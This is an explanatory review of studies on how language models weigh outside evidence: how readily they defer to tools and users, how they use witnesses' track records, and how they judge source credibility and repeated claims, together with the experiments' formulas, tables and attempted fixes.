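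The 33.7% is hard to reconcile with the result for GPT-5.5, which followed a false claim only 6% of the time when told to use its own knowledge. The two studies used different models and different kinds of passages. Jeripity Venkata picked false answers at random and warned the models that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues took plausible contradictions from real texts on questions with more than one acceptable answer, where a changed answer is easier to justify.

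The same problem affects models that grade other models' work. Sun and colleagues describe a passage that recommends treating toothache at home with motor oil and sandpaper. The question was whether toothache can be treated at home, and the expected answer was yes. GPT-4o was supposed to compare a reply based on the passage with that answer, but it marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous.

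### A formula for giving way

These studies count how often models switch. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) instead measures how much of its initial opinion a model keeps after seeing an outside answer. It reports more than ten million trials on twelve models in eight domains, including arithmetic, logic, physics and genetics. The models have at most 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

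One of their examples is 4 × 28 + 15. The answer is 127, but a calculator reports 137. Let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives to an answer *y* before it sees the report, and *p*(*y*) the probability afterwards. Kawada and Kellis propose that

$$p(y)\propto q(y)^{w}\times\begin{cases}B & \text{if } y \text{ is the reported answer}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The power *w* controls how much the initial opinion counts, and *B* is a boost for the reported answer. Dividing the expression for 127 by the one for 137 gives the odds:

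$$\frac{p(127)}{p(137)}=\left(\frac{q(127)}{q(137)}\right)^{w}\times\frac{1}{B}$$

In log-odds, the power is a multiplier, so *w* is the share of the initial opinion that survives:

$$\text{final log-odds}=w\times\text{initial log-odds}-\log B$$

Bayes' rule is the special case in which *w* = 1 and *B* is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a model initially favors 127 over 137 by 9 to 1, and the calculator's report is 4-to-1 evidence for 137. A Bayesian divides 9 by 4 and still favors 127 by 2.25 to 1. A model that raises its initial odds to the power 0.4 starts from 9^0.4, or about 2.4. Dividing by 4 leaves odds of about 0.6 to 1 for 127, so the model switches to 137. With these numbers, the model switches whenever the power is below about 0.63.

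Kawada and Kellis estimated the power by showing a model several wrong answers to the same problem. If one wrong answer starts 2 units of log-odds ahead of another, a Bayesian who gives both reports the same boost will still put it ahead by 2 after seeing them, but a model with a power of 0.4 will put it ahead by only 0.8. For the nine models tested on arithmetic, the power ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.85 when a user proposed the answer and from 0.00 to 0.44 when a tool did. Every model had a lower power for the tool than for the user.

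A power below 1 doesn't quite prove that a model is irrational. The wrong answer 137 comes from an easy slip, carrying a 4 instead of a 3 when multiplying 28 by 4. If the source often makes that slip too, its report of 137 is weaker evidence than a report of 163 would be, so a Bayesian would give 137 a smaller boost. Since the model also rates 137 as more plausible than 163, the estimated power would be below 1 even for a perfect Bayesian. But this can't explain the difference between tools and users. A user's slips should resemble a model's more than a calculator's faults do, so the power should be lower for users, but it is higher.

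The boost mattered even more than the power. It ranged from 7 to 36 in natural log-odds. Even a boost of 7 multiplies the odds by about 1,100, which would overturn odds of 9 to 1 at any power. A boost of that size can be reasonable. If a calculator is right 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 100 wrong values, the likelihood ratio for any value it reports is 99 × 100, or about 9.2 in log-odds. But a boost of 36 multiplies the odds by about four million billion, and no ordinary source is reliable enough to justify that.

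The formula also implies that the order of messages matters, because each new message shrinks the effect of everything before it. For example, the model with a power of 0.4 might start at odds of 9 to 1 for 127, then read one message that favors 137 by 4 to 1 and another that favors 127 by 4 to 1. A Bayesian would end at 9 to 1 in either order. The model ends at about 3.3 to 1 for 127 if the message for 127 comes last, but at about 0.6 to 1, which gives the wrong answer, if that message comes first. When Kawada and Kellis tried two messages in both orders, the later one counted for more, but by less than the formula predicts.

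Because a model keeps some of its initial opinion, it is easiest to mislead with an error it is already likely to make. Kawada and Kellis recorded each model's most common wrong answer to a problem and later presented it as an outside answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time, but other wrong answers of similar size only 6% of the time. A second copy of the same model would therefore be a poor source of advice, because it would tend to suggest the mistakes that the first copy is likely to accept.

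### Rejecting an answer and then using it

Language models can adopt a wrong outside answer even when the answer is easy to check. Kawada and Kellis tested models on logic puzzles in which the solver must set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition in a set holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the conditions. When the researchers asked the models to solve a puzzle and showed them a proposed solution that broke at least one condition, each of the twelve models adopted it in 93% to 100% of trials.

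In separate trials, the same models judged the same proposals and could write out their working. Eleven of the twelve models rejected at least 90% of the faulty proposals. Qwen3-32B rejected all of them when judging, but adopted all of them when it had to solve the puzzles.

The verdict and the solution came from different conversations, so a model that gave a wrong answer may not have known it was wrong. When the models had to give a one-word verdict without writing out any working, ten of them did no better than chance at telling good proposals from bad. They needed to write out the check, and they apparently didn't do so when solving. On the physics and biology problems, where they could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, ten of the models typically wrote no more than 33. Gemma-4-31B, the exception, adopted a wrong answer 93% of the time when it had to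 reply tersely, 45% when it wrote a little first, and 21% when it wrote the most.

But failure to check can't be the whole explanation. A sum's last digit is easy to check, so a model can reject 138 for 4 × 28 + 15 without working out the total. Kawada and Kellis could tell from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity, well above chance, whether a proposed number had the right last digit. When they strengthened or weakened that signal, Llama's answer barely changed, so it had the relevant information but hardly used it. The same intervention clearly changed Gemma-4-E4B's answers.

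### Why the same advice helps weak models and harms strong ones

Kawada and Kellis also grouped problems by how often a model solved them alone. On problems it almost never solved, seeing a wrong answer close to the right one raised its success rate from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because the hint revealed the rough size of the answer. On problems it solved 76% of the time, the same kind of hint cut its success rate to 22%. The same model can therefore be "weak" on one problem and "strong" on another.

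The formula explains the harm, because a power below 1 hurts a model most when it is sure of the right answer. At a power of 0.4, odds of 99 to 1 shrink to about 6 to 1, while even odds don't change.

Whether advice is worth taking depends on how often it is right. Let *G* be a model's accuracy without advice, and let *P*₊ and *P*₋ be its accuracy after right and wrong advice. If the source is right with probability *r*, the model's accuracy with advice is

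$$rP_{+}+(1-r)P_{-}$$

and, as long as right advice leaves the model more accurate than wrong advice does, this exceeds *G* when

$$r>\frac{G-P_{-}}{P_{+}-P_{-}}$$

Suppose a model answers correctly 95% of the time after correct advice and 25% of the time after wrong advice. If the source is right 80% of the time, the model's accuracy is 81%. That is a large gain for a model that would get 30% alone and a loss for one that would get 90%. No fixed amount of trust in the source suits both, because the weaker model benefits from any source that is right more than about 7% of the time, while the stronger one benefits only if the source is right more than about 93% of the time.

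### How the disagreement is worded

Kawada and Kellis found that when a user disagreed with a model, all nine arithmetic models were more likely to accept a wrong number if the user wrote "my calculator showed" than if the user wrote "I believe the answer is". This difference is reasonable if the user is honest, since calculators are better than people at arithmetic, but the model can't check whether the user used a calculator.

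*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of expressing a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The analysis covered 16 models and used only facts that each model had learned. A model counted as persuaded only if it answered yes when asked whether London is the capital and no when asked whether Paris is.

Appeals to authority persuaded models more than average, while weak claims ("might be") and reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes...") persuaded them less, as they would a careful listener. Talking to the model as if to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") was among the most persuasive approaches, though it would not especially impress a careful listener. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" also worked well. So did suppositions, although a model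 that answers yes after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be answering under that assumption.

In the Llama and Gemma families, larger models tended to give way to the outside answer less often. Most models trained to follow instructions also gave way less often than the versions without that training, but Qwen3-8B gave way 18 percentage points more often.

### Are models too conciliatory?

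Most of these experiments could only show models accepting outside answers too readily, because those answers were usually false. A model that ignored every document would have done very well. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou tested both for accepting false answers and for rejecting correct ones, using 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. They gave six models either a correct document or one with an altered answer, such as a dose multiplied by a factor from 0.1 to 10.

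When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it followed the document 61% of the time. The 2024 version of Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. When the model was wrong and the document was right, both switched to the document's answer about 90% of the time. Claude Opus kept far more of its right answers while accepting corrections about as often, so it is fair to say that GPT-4o followed documents too readily on these questions. Models followed the document less often when its error was more extreme. Those whose probabilities the researchers could see also followed it less often when they had given their own answer a higher probability.

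Deferring to an outside source is sensible on questions that a model often gets wrong. The models in Jeripity Venkata's study answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, and a decent reference work would do better. Kawada and Kellis tested arithmetic problems of middling difficulty, using a source that is right 80% of the time and close when it is wrong. Compared with consulting the source only when that helps, always consulting it lowered accuracy by at most 9.5 percentage points, while never consulting it lowered accuracy by 18 to 35 points.

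"Conciliatory" also misdescribes much of this behavior. On the equal weight view, the diner who meets a peer's contrary answer should end up about 50% confident in their own. A model that starts at 9 to 1 for its own answer, with a power of 0.4 and a boost of 7, ends up more than 99% confident in the other answer. A shift that large would be right if the other answer came from an expert, but the models will treat a source as an expert because of its label or tone.

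A conciliatory reasoner would at least become less confident after reading evidence against its answer. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to state their confidence in their answers after reading various kinds of evidence. Only GPT-4o became significantly less confident after reading evidence that conflicted with the right answer. On science questions, its average confidence fell from 0.925 to 0.875 after conflicting evidence, but to 0.861 after irrelevant passages, which should have made no difference.

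The models defer too readily on questions they can already answer, and they judge the reliability of sources badly. Making them defer less on all questions would fix the first problem but lose many useful corrections. When two passages disagree, models already favor the one that matches their memory.

### Contested issues

Matters of opinion have no correct answer against which to judge whether a model has moved too far. Triedman and Shmatikov tested nine models on 107 such issues from a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. Without any arguments to read, the models often consistently took one side. In 39% of model-issue pairs, at least 95% of replies agreed. Yet for eight of the nine models, adding a single opposing argument to a one-sided set shifted the replies by more than 50 percentage points on at least one issue.

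For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether historic statues should come down when it had no arguments to read. It supported removal every time when it read only arguments for removal, and opposed it 97% of the time when it read only arguments against. That looks like an overreaction, because a long-running debate has arguments on both sides whichever side is right, so reading only one side's arguments reveals more about who picked them than about the issue. But the prompts made the model choose a side, so even a slight lean could have produced the same answer every time, and the percentages reveal little about its confidence.

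Triedman and Shmatikov also gave each model an open-mindedness score, which rises when arguments reverse the model's usual position. Grok 3 scored highest on the ten most divisive issues. A reversal after a balanced set of arguments counts three times as much as one after a one-sided set. This weighting raises the scores of models that are easy to move, even though a balanced set usually gives the least reason to change sides. The researchers do not treat a higher score as better.

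Some arguments moved models in the opposite direction. Arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12 percentage points more likely to support a ban. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control in 83% of trials without arguments, but it stopped refusing once the prompt included arguments, even when they were evenly balanced. This suggests that it hadn't been refusing because the question was contested, since balanced arguments don't make the question any less contested.

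## Two witnesses with different track records

A label such as "tool" or "user" only hints at how reliable a source is. The source's track record is better evidence, and some experimenters include it in the prompt. If one witness was right in seven of eight earlier cases and another in only four, a reader with no other evidence should believe the first. Most strong models can tell which witness has the better record, but many still answer as if the records made little or no difference.

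### When to believe a witness

David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony*, 2018). Philosophers disagree about what makes it reasonable to take someone's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares two people who tell you that your team won last night. One is a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter, and the other is a stranger. You are clearly justified in believing the friend.

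The stranger is a harder case. Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Some want evidence that people generally tell the truth, while others want evidence about this speaker on this occasion. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, think a hearer may believe what people say unless there is a reason to doubt it. Their opponents object that this would justify believing a random blogger. But reductionism seems to imply that three-year-olds can't learn from what their parents tell them, because they haven't had time to check whether their parents are reliable.

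This dispute matters less when two witnesses contradict each other. Each one's word is then a reason to doubt the other's, so a general presumption of trust can't settle who is right, and both camps have reason to look at the witnesses' records. (A strict reductionist would have trouble with language models, since the record in a prompt is itself something a model has only on someone's word.)

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, or guarding against misinformation. The paper compares this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust each other not to collide but still watch where everyone is going. People can be vigilant about a claim or about the person making it. A good source must be competent and willing to share what they know, and this can vary with the topic and the situation. For example,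 someone may be trustworthy about Japanese prints, but less so when selling one.

*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment on how children use track records. One speaker names familiar objects correctly and another names them incorrectly, and preschoolers then prefer to learn new things from the accurate speaker. In *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014) asked 96 four- and five-year-olds to choose between a confident speaker who had been wrong and a hesitant one who had been right. The older the children were, the more they favored the hesitant speaker.

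### The binder in the cabinet

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 fictional scenarios. Their tests fall into five groups, or tracks: whether a model can identify facts about the evidence; how it combines several kinds of evidence; whether it uses track records; how it handles time, order and repetition; and whether it answers correctly once a trusted record settles the matter.

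In one scenario, the model must judge from the evidence whether reference binder LO-0001 is more likely to be in the upper or the lower cabinet at 14:00. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00. Two observers later report different cabinets, and their evidence shows the location but only part of the binder's identifier. The prompt also includes eight earlier cases for each observer, with trusted checks of what they reported. The first observer was right in seven and the second in four, which is no better than chance.

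The researchers then exchange the two records and leave everything else alone. If *B* is the location that the second observer reports, the effect of the exchange is

$$P(\text{model chooses }B\mid\text{second has the better record})-P(\text{model chooses }B\mid\text{first has the better record})$$

A model that always sides with the observer who has the better record scores 100 percentage points, and a model whose choices don't depend on the records scores 0. In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model which observer was right more often.

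The table gives results for eight of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The first column of figures is the percentage of correct answers to that separate question. The other columns show how many percentage points each model's choices moved when the researchers changed one feature.

| Model | Identifies better observer | Records exchanged | Evidence quality | Independence | Event time | Text order |
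|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 | 69.5 | −28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 |
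| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 44.2 | −8.2 |

All eight models almost always identified the better observer, but the effect of swapping the records ranged from 0 to 100 points across models. The pattern held in 80 scenarios with more natural wording, although GPT-5.4's effect rose to 16.2 points. When an additional trusted record gave the binder's location at 14:00, all eight answered correctly at least 96% of the time, so a test with only settled questions like this would have shown little difference between them.

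### Recognising a record without using it

In the scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B identified the better observer under both arrangements, swapping the observers' records still moved its choices by only 0.7 points. Confusion about which observer was better therefore does not explain why it ignored the records.

But despite the 99.2% figure, it often got the observers' records wrong. When the two observers had equal records, it never gave the right answer, although "equal" was one of the options. In a separate test, it reported both observers' exact scores correctly only 54.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 also had trouble with equal records, recognising them 83% of the time when both observers had been right four times, but only 4.3% when both had been right seven times.

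The answer format may also matter. The models had to reply with just an option letter, and the Qwen models ran with their thinking mode off. The proprietary models used their providers' own settings, which may explain part of the difference between GPT-6 Sol and the Qwen models. A model might compare the records only when prompted to. Similarly, the models that Kawada and Kellis tested could reject a faulty solution when judging it but adopted it when solving the puzzle themselves.

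*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) gives some support to this explanation. In an invented village, one forecaster had predicted the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10. Six models could reason briefly before rating, from 0 to 100, how likely a claim was to be true. Qwen3.5-27B rated new river forecasts 41.1 points higher when they came from the better forecaster, close to the 40-point gap between the forecasters' records (90% and 50%). But Guan also asked for a rating instead of a choice, and the prompts had no trusted earlier record of the river level that competed with the forecast, so the brief reasoning may not explain the difference.

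Two other studies found a gap between how models judge evidence and how they use those judgments. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 mostly older models questions with numerical answers, then told them what a named news outlet had supposedly answered. The models revised their answers by about as much for unreliable outlets as for reliable ones. When the researchers had the models rate each outlet first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with published reliability scores. The size of the revisions correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, but at only 0.09 with the published scores. So the models misjudged some outlets and only partly used their own judgments. Ashkinaze and colleagues treat a correlation of 1 as the ceiling, which is too strict, because a sensible revision also depends on how far the outlet's answer is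 from the model's first answer and how sure the model was of its own.

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure such as customer retention. One source reported a margin of error far too narrow for its sample of 2,400. Each of the six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when reviewing that claim alone. Yet across three such topics, impossible statistics added about 74% as much to a source's influence as valid ones did. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the narrow range suspicious in its reasoning but still gave the source "significant weight". Giving the source some weight is defensible, since it also described a plausible method, but impossible numbers shouldn't make it more persuasive.

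### Is it a mistake to ignore the records?

Zhang and colleagues don't mark either cabinet as the correct answer. The scenario doesn't establish where the binder was at 14:00, and the better observer is sometimes wrong. The reasonable choice depends on how much weight to give the 10:00 record, which the scenario doesn't specify either.

Bayes' rule shows why the track records matter. Suppose the records give each observer's true accuracy, the observers err independently, and both reports are about this binder. A report from the observer who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7. A report from the observer who is right half the time has a ratio of 1, so it changes nothing. If the two cabinets were equally likely beforehand, the odds become 7 to 1 in favor of the cabinet the better observer named. Swapping the observers' records would then always reverse the choice.

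But suppose the trusted record puts the binder in the upper cabinet at 10:00, and binders stay where they are nine times out of ten. The odds for the upper cabinet then start at 9 to 1. They rise to 63 to 1 (a credence of 98%) if the better observer also reports the upper cabinet, and fall to 9 to 7 (56%) if the better observer reports the lower one. A Bayesian would choose the upper cabinet both times and score 0 on the exchange, despite being much less confident in the second case.

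A presumption of trust would also shrink the effect. Suppose a hearer treats every new witness as if they had been right in eight of ten cases. Adding each observer's actual record to that gives 15 out of 18 for the better observer and 12 out of 18 for the other, or likelihood ratios of 5 and 2. When they disagree, the odds shift toward the better observer's report by a factor of only 2.5, and a modest preference for the 10:00 record could outweigh that shift. The incomplete identifiers weaken both reports further, because an observer may have seen a different binder.

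A score of 0 therefore doesn't prove that a model is irrational. Nor does a score of 100 prove that it weighs evidence well, because a model that always followed the better record, however small the difference and however strong the other evidence, would also score 100. Testing several pairs of records, and asking for probabilities as well as choices, would help tell these cases apart.

Sometimes there is a clear standard. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small models multiple-choice questions with four options and a hint from a predictor with a stated accuracy *r*. If its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the likelihood ratio for the option it names, compared with any other option, is

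$$\frac{r}{(1-r)/3}=\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

At 25% accuracy the ratio is 1, so the hint should have no effect. At 0% the hint rules the option out. Yet small Qwen and Gemma models became substantially more likely to choose the named option in both cases. They could respond to negative evidence, because they moved away from an option when the hint was that it was not the answer. In another test, hints from "my friend" and "my dog" had nearly the same average effect.

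A witness's record should also count for more on some topics than on others. Five of the six models that Guan tested gave the better river forecaster extra credit on the natural causes of village events, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but little or none when the forecaster blamed spirits. That is reasonable if skill at predicting river levels reveals nothing about spirits. However, the models also rated the spirit explanations as very unlikely from the start, which could explain the difference. When Guan asked them to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, the difference remained in four of the five and disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B.

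### Independence, time and order

The evidence-quality column shows the effect of including the full identifier in the observers' evidence instead of part of it. The effect was at most 12 points for the models in the table. The independence column compares reports based on separate original observations with reports based on the same one.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 responded most to whether reports were independent. This is reasonable when observers are reliable, because a copied observation adds no evidence. The effect is an average over observers who had been right in seven of eight cases and observers who had been right in four. GPT-5.4's average was 70.2 points, and no effect can exceed 100, so its choices moved by at least 40 points even with the weaker observers. If those observers are right only half the time, their reports carry no evidence, even when independent. A strong prior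 belief that observers are reliable could justify some of the movement.

GPT-6 Sol barely responded to independence in this test. Its choices moved by 94.3 points when both observers' records improved from four correct reports to seven, so a single report from a good observer may have been enough to determine its choice. In a different test, two messengers passed on either the same observation or two separate ones. That difference moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42.3 points, so its response to independence evidently depends on what else is in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's choices moved by 27.0 points in that test, but also by 17.3 points when one messenger repeated a report.

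In the event-time test, the later reports described either 08:00 or 12:00. A report about 08:00 shouldn't override a trusted record from 10:00, but a report about 12:00 might. GPT-6 Sol made this distinction almost every time. A smaller effect, such as Claude's 25.3 points, is harder to interpret, because a model that trusts the 10:00 record over any later report would also show little change.

Text order is the clearest test of rationality here. The prompts give the time of every event, so the order of the paragraphs should not affect a model's choice, whatever it believes about binders or witnesses. A negative figure means that a model favored whatever came later in the text. Qwen3.5-27B favored the later text by 43.7 points, while InternVL3.5-14B favored the earlier text by 39.4 points. GPT-5.4 averaged −13.8, but order hardly mattered for reports about 08:00 and moved its choices by 26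 points for reports about 12:00.

### Making the records count

Zhang and colleagues also tried to change how three Qwen models used the evidence. They added one of four things just before the question: irrelevant text, a prose restatement of the relevant facts, the same facts in a structured ledger, or the ledger with a weighting principle. The principle was to consider reliability, evidence quality, independence and event time, and not to decide by the order of the text.

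Each cell below gives the effect of swapping the records, followed by the effect of text order, both in percentage points across all 500 scenarios.

| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 / 16.7 | 1.0 / −41.8 | 4.6 / −26.7 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 / 34.9 | 0.2 / −16.0 | 0.8 / −11.7 |
| Facts restated | 0.2 / 26.4 | 25.6 / −6.6 | 13.6 / −3.3 |
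| Ledger | 0.2 / 26.5 | 25.2 / −2.1 | 17.8 / −2.2 |
| Ledger and principle | 0.6 / 26.1 | 64.4 / −1.7 | 65.0 / −1.4 |

Restating the facts increased the effect of the records in the two larger models, even though it added no evidence. That counts against the idea that these models had already weighed the records carefully and found them too weak. Arranging the facts as a ledger changed the effect little further, but adding the principle raised it by another 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and 47.2 points in Qwen3.6-27B. Irrelevant text alone removed much of the order effect, which may therefore have depended partly on how close the last piece of evidence was to the question.

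The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not use the records in any condition, and every addition made it more sensitive to text order. In this model, the principle increased the difference between two separate observations and two copies of one observation to 58.2 points, from 36.2 with the ledger. In Qwen3.5-27B, the principle lowered the effect of event time from 82.3 to 70.5 points and strengthened the effect of the records. All three models still answered every question correctly when a trusted record settled it.

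In an earlier test on 300 scenarios, the researchers added only the observers' exact scores. This raised the effect of swapping the records from 0.3 to 21.7 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 4.7 to 23.0 in Qwen3.6-27B. These two models may have had trouble extracting the scores from the original text. Qwen3.8-27B stayed at 0.0 even with the scores written out, so difficulty with counting can't explain its choices.

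The weighting principle shows that the larger models can use track records when told to, but not that they use them in the right proportion, because the scenarios have no correct proportion to compare with. Pradhan and Goley knew which statistics were impossible, so they could check whether instructions helped models distinguish good evidence from bad. They measured a source's influence on a scale from 0, where the model follows the other sources, to 1, where it adopts the source's figure. A checklist of statistical errors reduced the influence of impossible statistics on Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.39, but it also reduced the influence of valid ones by 0.18. They call the general pattern blanket skepticism, but that is too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose reductions were 0.22 for impossible statistics and only 0.04 for valid ones.

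## A repeated claim against a more credible source

The prompts about the binder listed how often each witness had been right, but most documents a model retrieves identify their source only by name, such as a newspaper's title or a username. The model then has to rely on what it associates with that kind of source. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Schuster, Gautam and Markert tested which kinds of source models believe, and whether repeating a claim can outweigh a more credible source.

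The dataset began with 373 invented people, buildings, companies and other entities, each described in a table. Changing one value at a time gave 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. For example, one table gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 15 October 1986 and the other gives 14 August 1987, while everything else matches. Because the entities were invented, no model could have memorised the answer. The sources were also invented, and included government agencies (the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights), local newspapers, private individuals (Natalie Kennedy) and social media users (@GrantedMortal7505).

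The 13 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each chose between the two values by answering A or B. When the tables had no source labels, the models chose the altered value 49% to 54% of the time, so it was about as plausible to them as the original.

### Measuring a preference for a source

Suppose source *x* supports one answer and source *y* supports the other. The source preference for *x* over *y* is

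$$SP=P(x\text{'s answer}\mid\text{tables with source labels})-P(x\text{'s answer}\mid\text{same tables without labels})$$

averaged over all the pairs. A positive score means that the labels moved the model toward the answer from *x*.

Many models favor the table that comes first, or the one that comes last, and this could be mistaken for a preference for a source. Schuster and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders and compared each order with an unlabelled version. Suppose a model gives the 1986 date a probability of 80% when that table comes first and 30% when it comes second, and adding the labels raises these to 85% and 45%. The source preference is the average of the two increases, 5 and 15 points, which is 10 points. A model that always picks the first table scores 0.

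Strongly favoring one position can therefore hide a source preference. Models with more position bias tended to have weaker source preferences, so the researchers consider their estimates conservative.

### Registries, newspapers and usernames

Every model preferred a table with a named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 models ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media users. In the combined ranking, government agencies came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. This order stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the answer labels.

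Part of the government sources' lead may come from expertise. The researchers matched the agencies to the subject, so the source for Sarah Kim's date of birth was a civil registry. A registry should be more reliable than a newspaper on a date of birth, but it might not be on a concert.

All the models also tended to favor more popular sources, choosing newspapers with circulations of at least 25,000 over those with at most 5,000, and social media accounts with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. The preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just favoring larger numbers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

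When the researchers directly asked the models which source was more credible, without any tables, the models usually favored the same source more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, they significantly favored the other one. A model's answer about credibility therefore doesn't reliably predict which source's facts it will repeat.

### Counting witnesses and counting text

Earlier studies had found that models tend to follow the majority. As examples, Schuster and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues, who did the experiments with freshly written false passages, and Jin and colleagues (2024). But a claim made by more sources usually also appears more often in the prompt, so a model could be responding to the number of sources or to the repetition.

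To separate the two, the researchers tested one government table against social media accounts in three arrangements. They gave two accounts identical tables, named the same two accounts above a single table, or repeated one account's table. The figures below show, in percentage points, how far each arrangement shifted the models' source preferences compared with one account and one table.

| | One account | Two accounts |
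|---|---|---|
| Claim appears in one table | 0 (baseline) | 6.17 |
| Claim appears in two tables | 30.04 | 33.90 |

A second table shifted the models by about 28 to 30 points, while a second account shifted them by about 4 to 6. These are averages of absolute shifts, so the differences between them are approximate. With two tables, all 13 models favored the social media claim, even when both tables came from the same account. With two accounts above one table, they still favored the government.

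A model can be right to side with two accounts against a registry. If the registry is right 90% of the time, the odds in favor of its claim are 9 to 1. Two independent accounts that are each right 75% of the time give combined odds of 3 × 3 = 9 to 1 for the opposing claim, which balances the registry, and more accurate accounts should outweigh it. Some models also had only a slight initial preference for the government (3.4 points for Gemma-3-4B), and if two kinds of source are almost equally reliable, two accounts should outweigh one.

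The mistake becomes clear only from comparing the three arrangements. A reader who counts witnesses would respond to the second account and ignore a second copy of one account's table, since the copy adds no witness. The models did nearly the opposite. Two names above one table might have had so little effect because the models treated them as a joint statement or missed the second name, but that wouldn't explain the 30-point shift from a copy.

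When the researchers repeated a table marked "No source available", most models came to prefer it to a table with a named source. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, so the source labels did weaken it somewhat.

People show a similar weakness, called the illusory truth effect, in which a statement seems truer if they have seen it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) had language models rate statements in a simulated social media feed, and repetition raised the truth ratings of some models but not others. The effect may also depend on the task. When a model has to choose between two conflicting statements instead of rating one, even a small bias toward familiar text can decide the answer.

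### Teaching a model to ignore copies

Schuster and colleagues first added instructions telling the models to identify the sources on each side, assess their credibility and not let simple repetition influence the choice. This moved the models back toward preferring the government. The instructions generally helped more when one account was repeated than when two accounts agreed, which is reasonable because a second account is some evidence. But in most cases they did not restore the original ranking of sources. The main exception was the largest Llama model, which has 70 billion parameters.

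They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, which means that they trained it further on examples of the task. They kept a frozen copy of the model, the teacher *t*, and trained another copy, the student *s*. Each example had an unrepeated version *U*, with two conflicting tables, and a repeated version *R*, in which one of the tables appeared twice. Training minimised the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(U)\big)+0.8\,D\big(t(U)\,\|\,s(R)\big)$$

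*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The term weighted 0.2 keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The term weighted 0.8 trains the student to answer the repeated version as the teacher answered the unrepeated one.

Suppose the teacher gives the registry's date a probability of 60%, but the student gives it only 30% after seeing the rival table twice. The divergence is

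$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7}\approx 0.19$$

and training pushes the student back toward 60%. A further 200 training steps used only the unrepeated prompts, to preserve the original source preferences.

The training examples used newspapers and private individuals, while the test used government agencies and social media users. The table shows the results in percentage points. The trained model also had an instruction to consider credibility, so the improvement may not be due to training alone.

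| Gemma-3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of repetition, government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Effect of repetition, government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 |
| Preference for government over no source | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Preference for government over social media | 3.4 | 9.1 |

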